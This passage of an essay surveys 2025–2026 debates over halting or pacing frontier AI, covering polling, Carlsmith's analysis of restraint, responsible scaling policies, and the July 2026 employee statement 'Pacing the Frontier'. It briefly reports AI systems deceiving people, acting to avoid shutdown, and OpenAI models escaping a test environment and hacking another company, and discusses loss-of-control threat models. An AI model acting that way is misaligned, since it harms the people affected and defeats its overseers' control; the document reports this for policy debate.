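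The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the 5% as supporting the "status quo of fast, unregulated development", but the answer they had chosen was "as quickly as possible". Another 11% or so wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, which many people would also call the status quo. Bryson Gillette counts both groups as "bought in", 16% in total, and classes another 16% as ambiguous. The fair comparison is therefore 64% against 16%, still a lead of four to one. Tegmark counted the 11% on his side when he said that 95% of Americans don't want a race.

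Respondents could also support several approaches to regulation at once, and some apparently supported nearly all of them. Among people who work in AI, 52% backed unrestricted development and even more backed heavily regulated development, so some must have endorsed both. The 64% support for an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe comes from this part of the survey. That makes it less reliable than the identical figure for superhuman AI, where people had to choose a single position.

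Bryson Gillette also found that people who knew more about AI were more cautious. Among people who scored high on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. But some questions tested whether people knew that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Someone who had read a lot about AI risk would have scored well on those questions, so part of the link between knowledge and caution comes from how the firm measured knowledge.

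## The arguments among safety researchers for and against a halt

Many safety researchers who argue against a halt share PauseAI's fear that advanced AI could kill everyone, but they doubt that a halt would last, or they worry about what governments would have to do to enforce one. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, examines both sides at length in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He concludes that slowing AI deserves serious effort, but that safety researchers should not abandon technical work to campaign for it.

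### The case for being able to slow down

Carlsmith starts from three abilities that he thinks safe development requires. "Safety progress" is the ability to develop more capable AI safely, "risk evaluation" is the ability to tell how dangerous the next step would be, and "capability restraint" is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. Capability restraint includes a single company slowing down as well as a worldwide halt.

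He argues that safety work takes time, and that if developers run out of time at any stage, the next generation of AI may destroy humanity. AI systems that do alignment research would speed the work up, but they would need time too. People can reject the argument by denying that any realistic scenario ends this way. If they accept that some do and still rule out restraint, he writes, then for those scenarios "our plan is to die". The argument supports "building the brakes", so that people can stop if the evidence gets worse, but it doesn't show that anyone should stop now.

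Carlsmith thinks the race between countries may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Many people instead describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of a world order on its own terms. If its rival gets there first, it faces a 60% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of a world order on the rival's terms. If neither rushes, the eventual risk of extinction falls to 10%, and the resulting world is somewhere between the two sides' terms.

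Suppose that in this example extinction is worth 0, a world on your own terms 1, a world on your rival's terms *v*, and the compromise the average of the last two, (1 + *v*)/2. If your rival holds back, racing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2, so holding back is better unless you consider your rival's world almost as bad as extinction (*v* below about 0.11). If your rival races, staying out is worth only 0.4*v*, and you do better by racing too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and Carlsmith worries that countries will end up racing because each assumes the other will never cooperate.

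This result depends heavily on the assumption that going slowly reduces the risk to 10%. If it reduced the risk only to 40%, holding back would be worth 0.6 × (1 + *v*)/2, and *v* would have to be above 0.67. Two people who feel the same about China can therefore disagree about racing because one expects much more from a few extra years of safety research. Carlsmith also admits that a government that doesn't believe in the danger might race regardless and wouldn't want an agreement, which is worse than a prisoner's dilemma.

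Even a perfectly coordinated world would have reason not to wait indefinitely, because people would keep dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure, and civilisation would remain exposed to pandemics and nuclear war. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2026 that if only people alive today count, the best delay is a few years at most. By his reasoning, this holds even if the initial risk from superintelligence is 99%, because the best delay depends mainly on how fast that risk falls during the wait.

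Carlsmith is more favourable to waiting. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1%. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, even if a safe superintelligence would remove both of those other risks. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that yearly reduction for the first few years, though maybe not for decades. Bostrom's figure for the yearly risk of death is 2.5%, which Carlsmith considers too high.

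The same reasoning counts against some advocates. Carlsmith criticises people who would support restraint even if the total risk were 1% or less, or who would lift it only after something like a formal proof of safety. Eliminating a 1% risk would justify about 16 months of delay if the losses from delay are 0.75% a year, or ten years if they are 0.1% a year. The first rate applies if you care about the people now alive, and the second if you care about whether civilisation survives, so a good part of this dispute is about values.

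### Whether a halt would hold

In practice nobody can count on perfect coordination, and a company or country that stops alone may give rivals the lead. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of stopping alone. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead" by using its head start to work on safety, but in a close race that might give it only a few months. A developer that drops out can put more of its staff on safety research and publish the results, but the other developers will keep creating the danger it wanted to avoid.

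In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Katja Grace (2023) gives the usual reply that AI is not a normal arms race. In a normal arms race one side can win, but in this one the winner may be the AI. This is a good reason not to race against a rival who has stopped. It is less helpful to a researcher who thinks disaster is 15% likely if their own company builds human-level AI first and 30% likely if a competitor does. That researcher can hate the race and still think dropping out would make things worse.

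Within one country, the law can solve this problem by stopping everyone at once. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about such laws. He thinks a company whose work might kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and get it approved by a neutral third party. But a national law wouldn't bind other countries, and governments that don't trust each other would need to check that nobody was cheating.

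MIRI's draft treaty relies on keeping track of chips because AI's physical infrastructure is fairly easy to check. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe technical measures that governments could prepare in advance to make a coordinated halt possible. Although they write as MIRI researchers, their proposal is very close to Carlsmith's brakes. The remaining worry is that a country could expel the inspectors and start again. Carlsmith suggests that governments might deliberately build approved data centres in places vulnerable to attack, so that each side could destroy the other's if the agreement collapsed.

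Algorithms are much harder to monitor. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months, to match a leader who had paused, and a project with a hundredth would need about 53 months. The estimate's 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months per halving, so the first project could take from 17 to 47 months. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a halt, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, but AI systems that do research could speed it up again.

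MIRI's draft treaty would deal with this by banning the research itself. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be confident that nobody anywhere was doing it would be "extremely scary". He guesses that a large coalition controlling chips could be reasonably sure of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years and perhaps much longer, but he doubts that a halt could last for decades.

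*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper from MIRI's technical governance team, uses much the same facts to argue for urgency. As hardware spreads and algorithms improve, governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they later want to. The two arguments are compatible, but together they make it hard to decide when to halt. A halt would be easiest to enforce early, while dangerous training still needs enormous data centres, but researchers might learn more from a later halt because they could study models closer to the dangerous kind.

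A pause might also be followed by a burst of faster progress. If companies stopped training larger models for two years while algorithms kept improving at the old rate, the compute needed for a given result would halve three times. The same chips could then do eight times as much, and the first model trained after the pause would be a much bigger jump than usual. Newer chips would make the jump bigger still, which was Hassabis' objection to a long moratorium. Carlsmith counts such "overhangs" among the ways restraint could do harm, because society would have less time to adapt to the progress.

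The best answer to the concern that developers would quickly catch up after a pause is to pause more than training. The ideal pause in *We're Not Ready* would also cover production of the chips most useful for large training runs and any algorithmic work that would contribute significantly to more capable AI. It would end in steps, with developers advancing as far as they clearly could with negligible catastrophic risk and then stopping again. The whole process might plausibly take decades. This would leave little to catch up on, but governments would have to agree on and verify each added restriction. The 2023 letter covered only large training runs, so it would have provided hardly any of this protection.

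### What researchers would do with the time

Some safety researchers think they need access to the newest models to do their work. Some of them argue that safety research is most useful just before somebody builds dangerous AI, so developers should get as close as they can and then stop. They think an earlier halt would use up time when there is less to learn.

Researchers could still study existing models during a halt and would lose only the models that companies would otherwise have built. The objection that a halt would hold back safety research is therefore strong only if the important problems don't appear in today's models. Carlsmith wants any system of restraint to leave room for alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI, because human alignment researchers are "too scarce and slow".

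MIRI's leaders disagree with Carlsmith most about how to use the time a halt would provide. In 2024 MIRI wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares thought people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of ability. They wanted to make some humans smarter first and then have them solve the problem. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it depends on biological brains, because it would require developing the methods, creating the enhanced people and waiting for them to do the research. A halt of only a few years would end before they had finished, but MIRI's plan would look much more reasonable if a halt could last fifty years. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how long a halt could last, which depends on how well governments can police algorithms.

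Somebody would also have to decide when development could resume, which Carlsmith calls "green-lighting". Within one country, companies can show their methods to a regulator that keeps them secret, as drug companies do. This is much harder between rival countries. If the United States asks an international body to approve its next model, Chinese members of that body may see how the model works and pass the information to a secret project at home. The leading country would risk losing its advantage, and each approval could help anyone secretly violating the halt.

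A plain halt avoids this problem, because inspectors only need to check that nobody is training large models. In this respect, the strictest policy is easier to run than a moderate one with tests and approvals. Carlsmith accepts that a plain halt might be worthwhile if the danger were extreme enough, but he thinks governments are less likely to adopt a system with no plan for restarting. He also expects questions about restarting to become urgent quickly if some AI development starts to get around the halt.

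### Conditional commitments from 2023 to 2026

Carlsmith's preferred model for restraint is the responsible scaling policy (RSP), a conditional commitment tied to tests that a company runs as its models improve. Evan Hubinger argued for such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* (October 2023). He disclosed that he worked at Anthropic, had helped to draft its policy, and had previously spent three years at MIRI. He was pleased that campaigners were building public support for regulation, but he thought that pause advocacy lacked "any sort of coherent policy position" and left unclear how long a pause should last or what would end it. An RSP specifies both, since a company that fails a test has to stop until it meets the standard. In the comments, Hubinger added that he didn't consider RSPs sufficient and had nothing against stronger demands. He saw a good RSP as a way of carrying out a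 pause.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked on the idea of conditional commitments, defended them the same month. He also thought that if the world were united in wanting to minimise catastrophic risk, a long, well-enforced global pause would be better. So at least some people promoting these commitments thought they were the best policy available, even though they could imagine a better one.

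*Coordinated Pausing* extended the idea to several companies. If one developer's model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer would pause the relevant work, and the others would hear about it and pause theirs too. They would resume only after somebody had analysed the danger and put adequate precautions in place. A company that found a problem would then lose much less by admitting it.

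Hubinger's critics mostly liked the idea of conditions but did not trust the ones proposed. One replied to his post agreeing with almost all of it, but expected the tests to miss things and so thought a good policy would need conditions that did not depend on them. A participant in the same discussion feared that policymakers would get too favourable an impression of RSPs. Another critic, in the Alignment Forum comments, argued that concrete demands are useful only if they are the right ones, and warned that people under pressure to be specific may measure whatever is easy to measure and start to believe they understand the rest. A commenter pointed out that no company had published a policy that met Hubinger's standard. Anthropic came closest, by promising to write a new policy before it built models above a certain danger level.

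One commenter proposed a moratorium until governments had agreed internationally on acceptable RSPs. Hubinger and this commenter might have ended up with nearly identical rules, but Hubinger's approach would let companies continue until a test found a problem, while the commenter's would make them wait until good tests existed. Anyone who thought the next model was almost certainly harmless could easily prefer Hubinger's approach. The commenter also thought the next model was almost certainly harmless, but was not confident enough to put the risk below 1% for each tenfold increase in computation, and a 1% chance of everyone dying amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

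In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. The Center for AI Safety cited the decision in November, when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The change supports the critics' worry that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise before having to give up much to keep it. It also fits the argument against stopping alone, because a company that kept such a promise while its competitors carried on could lose its lead and leave the world no safer. Supporters of a halt and supporters of regulation can both cite the episode, which counts most against the hope that companies' own policies would be enough.

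Anthropic's position had always depended on being near the front of AI development. According to Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, chief executive Dario Amodei's idea is to build the most powerful AI first so that a safety-conscious company can set the norms for everyone else. Bau notes that technology companies' founding ideals tend to weaken with growth and competition, but he thinks critics should hold the companies to those ideals rather than just become cynical.

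By September, Amodei himself had become convinced that investing in safety was not enough and that capabilities had to improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic had looked for a middle way, because not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers and "building it too fast is reckless". His position is closer to Carlsmith's view than to support for a halt, since progress would continue and, in his words, "still seem fast".

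Hubinger's estimate of the danger also shows that these disagreements have little to do with optimism. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces a post from the same month in which Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Christiano was worried too. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he went on a podcast in November to warn that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down.

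### How much to ask for

Until late 2022, many safety researchers hardly discussed slowing AI down. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, tried to change this. She did not have a strong view on whether people should slow AI research, but she thought the natural first guess was "probably" and that her colleagues had dismissed the idea too quickly. She found it inconsistent that they were willing to spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence but considered it delusional to try to persuade many people not to build a dangerous one.

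Much of her essay argues that restraint in developing technology is common. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries barely pursue human cloning, and nuclear energy and genetically modified food have developed much more slowly than they could have. Valuable technologies can develop slowly even when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from it until 1939.

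Grace also thinks that people picture slowing AI as either terrorism or an impossible world agreement, and overlook the options in between. Funders could support different research, journals could publish fewer details, researchers could refuse certain work, and governments could limit the supply of chips. She adds that coordination doesn't always need a treaty. Hardly anyone eats sand, for example, because nearly everyone can see that it would be bad for them. If people saw dangerous AI the same way, much of the pressure to build it would disappear.

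These examples are good evidence that people can sometimes hold back a valuable technology, but weaker evidence about a technology that may decide which country is the most powerful. Grace includes biological weapons in her list, but as Carlsmith points out, the Soviet Union ran a huge secret bioweapons programme for years despite the international ban, which had no effective means of verification. A secret algorithms project would be at least as hard to find.

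Her essay also reports that some safety researchers felt that campaigning for slower progress would betray their friends at AI companies, whose goodwill helped ensure that those companies took safety seriously. People who want to keep their influence often argue more broadly that a researcher who demands a halt may lose the chance to get smaller safeguards adopted.

Scott (2026) reports in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* that Bengio has written an open letter asking workers at frontier AI companies to consider leaving. Somebody has to do safety work inside the companies as long as they keep building, so mass resignations by safety staff alone could easily backfire. Departures by people who make the models more capable would slow the work more directly, and they can also attract attention. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and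 accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Smith shows that X counted 170 million views of Coxon's post. This suggests that a researcher can have a lot of influence from outside, though one viral resignation doesn't prove that leaving is generally more effective than staying.

Grace (2026) doesn't think involving the public is very dangerous. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, she complains that some people treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" and expect wildly unpredictable results if anyone wakes it up. Carlsmith is more cautious. He supports informing people about the danger, but worries that badly designed efforts could cause a backlash or make AI safety a partisan issue without making anyone safer.

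Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting who is not the Barnett at MIRI, gives a different reason for asking for less. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he expects society to respond strongly to AI by default, which removes one reason to push for heavy regulation early. If he is right, campaigners may be adding to a reaction that would have been large enough anyway. But the timing of the reaction matters at least as much as its size, and a strong reaction would not help much in enforcing a halt if it came after secret projects had spread.

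All of these disagreements are about tactics, and people who share the same estimate of the risk and want the same eventual treaty can still disagree about whether to demand it today. Carlsmith thinks political will is the first and most important obstacle, but he warns against assuming that it won't change. He cites an example from Yudkowsky and Soares: the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. A similar effort might be enough to restrain AI, though the Allies had the advantage of a visible enemy.

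### What people are willing to risk

Grace is blunter in her November list than in her 2022 essay. She thinks it is "way, way, way more important" to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much. The people around her worry about regulating too heavily or getting the details wrong, but she considers the harm from either mistake tiny compared with the harm from regulating too little. She argues that most badly designed rules would just slow AI down by accident.

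That last step is doubtful, because some mistakes could cause other kinds of harm. Carlsmith's greatest concern about restraint is that it might concentrate power. Within a country, a regulator can refuse permission without building any AI itself, just as the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft without making them. No neutral authority exists to do this internationally. Governments might merge development into a single project, or one country might use military superiority to stop everyone else, and whoever was in charge could abuse that position.

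Supporters of a halt can answer that AI companies and governments may also gain enormous power if development continues unchecked. A halt would give other institutions time to prepare, and governments could divide oversight among several bodies and set expiry dates for their powers. Carlsmith takes these replies seriously but doesn't find them decisive. He notes that the distribution of power could easily get worse during a pause, while alignment research is unlikely to.

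He also thinks that safety researchers have been too unwilling to admit that restraint might cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian countries. Some of them say that permanent dictatorship could not be nearly as bad as extinction, or that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence anyway. Better evidence on alignment could change people's minds about the second claim, which is factual, but the first is a value judgment. In the two-country example, someone who values a world run by the rival at less than 0.11 would race even if the rival had stopped, and even if they accepted all of Carlsmith's estimates of the risk.

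The other long-term worry is that people might stop AI and never start again. Grace finds this hard to understand. She compares people who worry about this to a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She thinks people won't forget about AI if it would be so wonderful, and she sees no reason to assume that future generations will be less able to decide than the present one.

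Grace's own earlier examples make the worry about a long halt more reasonable than she suggests. The ban on strep A trials lasted about three decades, and nuclear energy is still held back in many places long after its supporters made their case. A thirty-year delay is short compared with the whole future, which is the comparison Grace has in mind when she says that "forever is a long time", but it would last most of the remaining life of a fifty-year-old hoping for a cure.

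Carlsmith believes that never developing superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he doesn't expect anyone to have that choice, because any real system of restraint would allow too much cheating to be permanent. Grace also considers a permanent stop unlikely, but her reason is that people would want to restart.

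## The July 2026 statement by AI company employees

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown yet, so their statement is much milder than FLI's two calls, but it had far more support inside the companies. FLI's list of prominent signatories in 2023 included nobody from OpenAI, while 330 OpenAI employees signed the 2026 statement on its first day. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company.

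### A single request

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of only a few sentences, says that the leading AI companies may be close to automating AI research. Its signatories see a real risk that AI capabilities would then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They write that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone and nobody has the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

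The signatories ask for nothing else. The statement sets no date for having the tools ready and no level of danger at which anyone should use them. It doesn't specify who would decide to use them or what they are, though they would presumably include ways to track chips and check training runs. "Pace" could mean anything from a slight slowdown to a complete stop. Lauren Deason, who works on evaluations at Meta, signed but commented that "much more clarity will be needed" about the phrase.

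The word "automated" also makes the request's scope unclear. Read literally, the request covers only AI research done by AI. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by June, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, so it would be hard to say which frontier research still counted as human. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed even though he wasn't sure that automated research was the right thing to pace, or the only thing that should be paced.

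According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the employees organised the statement with help from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, an advocacy group that works on state AI bills. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement. The text therefore had to suit campaigners, staff and at least one company's management, which probably explains much of its vagueness.

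### Who signed

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on the evening of its release, 867 named and 267 anonymous, according to a copy saved then by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). Andrew Trask estimated the same day what share of each company's staff had signed.

| Employer | First-day signatories | Estimated share of staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
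| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | no estimate |
| Others | 18 | no estimate |

Trask used slightly higher signature counts (546, 350 and 199), presumably because more people had signed by then, and divided them by the number of employees on LinkedIn. These denominators are rough because LinkedIn relies on people to update their own profiles, and its totals mix researchers with other employees. The Google figure is the least reliable because its denominator of 10,219 is far too small for all of Google and probably refers to DeepMind, while the signatories include people from Google Cloud and other parts of the company.

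About 4% of staff across the three companies had signed, but this is a poor measure of how many agreed, since the statement had been public for only a few hours. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, also points out that a much higher share of the best-known people had signed, and suspects that the organisers focused on them.

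Senior safety staff at all four main companies signed. They include Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google; Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety; Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk; and Hubinger and Carlsmith from Anthropic. But the signatories also include a recruiter, several salespeople and many engineers who make models more capable, so the total of 1,134 is not a count of safety researchers.

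Boaz Barak of OpenAI also signed. He is very probably the Boaz who refused to sign FLI's 2025 statement because he expected a vague prohibition to lead to bad laws. The July 2026 statement is at least as vague, but a vague request to develop tools commits people to much less than a vague ban does.

Almost a quarter of the first-day signatories withheld their names, including some at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both endorsed the statement. They may have been worried about future employers, visas or online abuse. Still, if so many people were unwilling to support such a mild statement publicly, signatures on stronger statements probably understate employees' support for them even more.

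### What the signatories wanted

Seventy people added a personal comment on the first day, and akrolsmir copied these as well. Perhaps half a dozen clearly want development to slow down now or soon. Most of the others want the option of slowing down, better coordination or more regulation. A few comments, such as "Think of all we love", are too general to classify.

Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous, but he expects that automated research could make it so over the next couple of years. He thinks people should obviously have the option to slow down. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, calls pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that may never be necessary and could do more harm than good if designed badly. She signed because she thinks nobody can design it well in the middle of a crisis. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist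 at Google, gives much the same reason.

Other signatories are already frightened. David Clyde, who works on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI, feels "quite afraid of all paths" without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Leo Gao, an OpenAI safety researcher, compares the automation of AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and writes that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, sees nothing to lose from slowing down collectively, a view Song would dispute.

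Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, goes furthest. He thinks people may soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". He wants governments to start building the trust and infrastructure that would make a ban possible at short notice, though he isn't asking for one now. Most of his comment is consistent with PauseAI's public message.

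Strong language doesn't come only from safety teams. Clyde helps make models more capable, and an operations manager at Anthropic called building smarter-than-human AI without knowing how to control it "insane and suicidal". Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team there, predicts only that "at some point" safety teams will meet problems they need more time to solve. A sample of seventy volunteers can't show how opinion varies by job, but it gives reason not to assume that safety staff want to slow AI development and everyone else wants to speed it up.

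People also meant different things by slowing down. Grace Atwood of Anthropic said that to her it means moving more of the industry's effort into safety, not doing less research and development. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines thinks many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands, which is also Carlsmith's main worry. Drago signed because he wants people to start work early on a mechanism that avoids this.

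Some signatories cared less about what the statement requested than about showing how many people agreed with it. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at every lab, in China as well as the United States, see that people at the other labs also think they need to slow down. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would create this common knowledge. If the race is a stag hunt, as Carlsmith suggests, even a vague statement could help by showing people in each company that their competitors are worried too.

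Signatories were just as divided in comments they made outside the statement's website. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy is "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight a permanent pause. A better-known colleague, roon, would press a magic button for a global slowdown today, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). He signed with his real name, but the organisers listed him under his pseudonym. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, does not know whether slowing down will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan.

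Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Fortune). This seems to describe most of the comments accurately, but it leaves out people like roon and Clyde.

### Soares and Mowshowitz on the wording

Soares went through the statement clause by clause and concluded that it was "decent by the standards of 2024" but made the danger sound much smaller than it is. Mowshowitz, who had called the statement the most important open letter in years, reproduced Soares's criticism and answered most of it.

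Soares disliked the statement's opening sentence, which says that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". He considers this a strange way to describe a disagreement among experts over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, somebody would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening sentence was the weakest. Soares called the next part, on automated research accelerating beyond human control, "solid".

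He then objected that the public would take "address emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes escape and hack a company, while many signatories are thinking of AI systems that replicate, improve themselves and eventually wipe out humanity. He also thought that "security measures" and "oversight" would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence, and that mentioning them makes the problem sound manageable by ordinary methods. Mowshowitz replied that "address emerging risks" was ambiguous on purpose, and that security and oversight are necessary, though not sufficient.

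Soares suggested replacing the list with "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz strongly agreed with this version but thought many people would not have signed the statement if it had included the word "stop". Soares called "pace" a weasel word, but Mowshowitz considered it a very good choice because it doesn't have the associations of "pause" or "shutdown".

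Mowshowitz's general defence of the broad wording is that it separates preparing to act from acting, so people who wanted governments to prepare could sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down or did not share a particular view of the risks. Until the security incident, he would have opposed making every lab slow down for its own sake, although he wanted any lab that failed safety tests to pause. He believes that a more explicit statement would have lost important signatories.

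The comments suggest that he is right about this. Hadfield, Song and Moore would probably not have signed a request for the option to stop, or would at least have hesitated. But Soares has a point about the drawback. A senator who reads the statement will learn that AI company employees are worried, but not that some of them fear extinction or which laws they would support. Soares acknowledged that the wording was probably the clearest the organisers could get, and was glad that the statement exists.

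### How advocates used the statement

Several advocacy groups welcomed the statement as a step towards what they already wanted. Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) called it "another step in the right direction" and mentioned the institute's own pause letter from three years earlier. The newsletter noted that Sutskever and Google DeepMind cofounder Shane Legg had signed by then. Krueger overstated the employees' request, describing the statement as a thousand employees begging the government to slow things down.

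The Center for AI Safety made a similar jump in its newsletter, *AISN #78*. The introduction to the story says the signatories argue that AI development "must be deliberately paced", but the newsletter later gives their actual request correctly and in full.

In a letter of 10 August to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, Senator Sanders (2026) demanded that all three companies pause immediately. In support, he wrote that the companies' top scientists had called for "a pause button". This is a fair description of the tools they asked for, but many signatories did not think it was time to pause.

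Sanders also quoted the companies' own conditional commitments. OpenAI had promised to halt further development if its models reached a "critical" level without strong safeguards, and Meta had made a similar promise. He argued that AI had now reached that level. These commitments supported an immediate pause better than the employees' statement did, because the companies had promised to stop. The argument was weaker against Anthropic, because Sanders quoted its promise from 2023 and the company had dropped its unilateral commitment in February.

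ControlAI and PauseAI want far more than the tools requested in the statement. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, thinks a globally enforced ban is the precondition for any attempt to develop superintelligence safely. He has also published a post titled *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, so he would probably distinguish a request for tools from a ban. PauseAI wants a pause now, and its FAQ explains why the group protests against OpenAI and Google even though both say they want regulation. Both groups could still support the tools, because the kind of treaty they want would need a way to check compliance.

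In September, the state lawmakers who led the writing of three laws on frontier AI safety published a letter through the New York State Assembly (2026) calling on all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately. In his comment, Schulman had similarly asked the labs to begin designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved. Amodei also published his own plan for pacing in September.

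### Objections from opponents of regulation

Criticism of the statement was mostly about China, hypocrisy and self-interest. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if the American labs paced themselves. That is a reasonable objection to a slowdown by American companies alone, but the signatories had asked for an international effort because they did not expect anyone to slow down alone.

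Whether China would join is less clear. Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google who signed, is more hopeful than most. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), he argues that avoiding a loss of control is as much in the Chinese government's interest as anyone's. He also notes that China's leading AI companies currently release their models openly, so the rest of the world would notice if they stopped. That would make it easier for Americans to trust the Chinese companies than the reverse. However, a company could keep releasing some models while secretly training a stronger one.

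Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, accused the signatories of bad faith. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote. Most of them couldn't, because a company can continue when an engineer stops work. Amodei could stop Anthropic, but OpenAI, Google and others would still be competing. The AI Daily Brief's criticism is harder to answer. The signatories include founders and chief scientists who could have proposed a date, draft criteria or a coalition, but they asked the government to begin the work instead. The newsletter also expects people outside the industry to interpret "competitive pressure" as an unwillingness to give up money that competitors are still making.

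Other opponents saw the statement as an attempt by the biggest companies to hold back smaller ones. The policy analyst Adam Thierer found it outrageous that the two leading American labs were asking for global constraints on the whole sector, and warned of a "global AI gatekeeper" that would leave the United States more vulnerable without restraining China. O'Callahan knows some of the other signatories and is sure they are sincere, but sincere people can still support a rule that protects their employer. A cap on the largest training runs would bind the leading companies first and help the rest catch up, whereas expensive licences would hold smaller companies back. The statement includes no design for the constraints, so neither side can show which effect they would have.

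Meta's leaders disagreed publicly. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the statement, and on the same day Zuckerberg complained that the rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". He said that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values".

A reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted that the statement would have much effect. The reader argued that open letters from employees work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated in 2023. The July 2026 statement instead tried to change the policy of a government that did not want to give international bodies control over an important military technology.

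### "Calling for a slowdown"

Many headlines wrongly reported that the employees had demanded a slowdown. For example, the websites of two local television stations, 6abc (2026) and Los Angeles's ABC7 (2026), ran CNN's wire story under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The story's first sentence repeats the mistake, saying that the employees had urged the government "to slow the pace" of AI development, but the second describes the request correctly.

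Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) made the same claim in its headline. So did Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, although its opening line says the staff want tools that would make it possible to slow AI "if necessary". Washenko (2026) reported a different request in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*. Some signatories do want regulation, and one from Anthropic asked for immediate binding oversight, but the statement doesn't propose any regulation.

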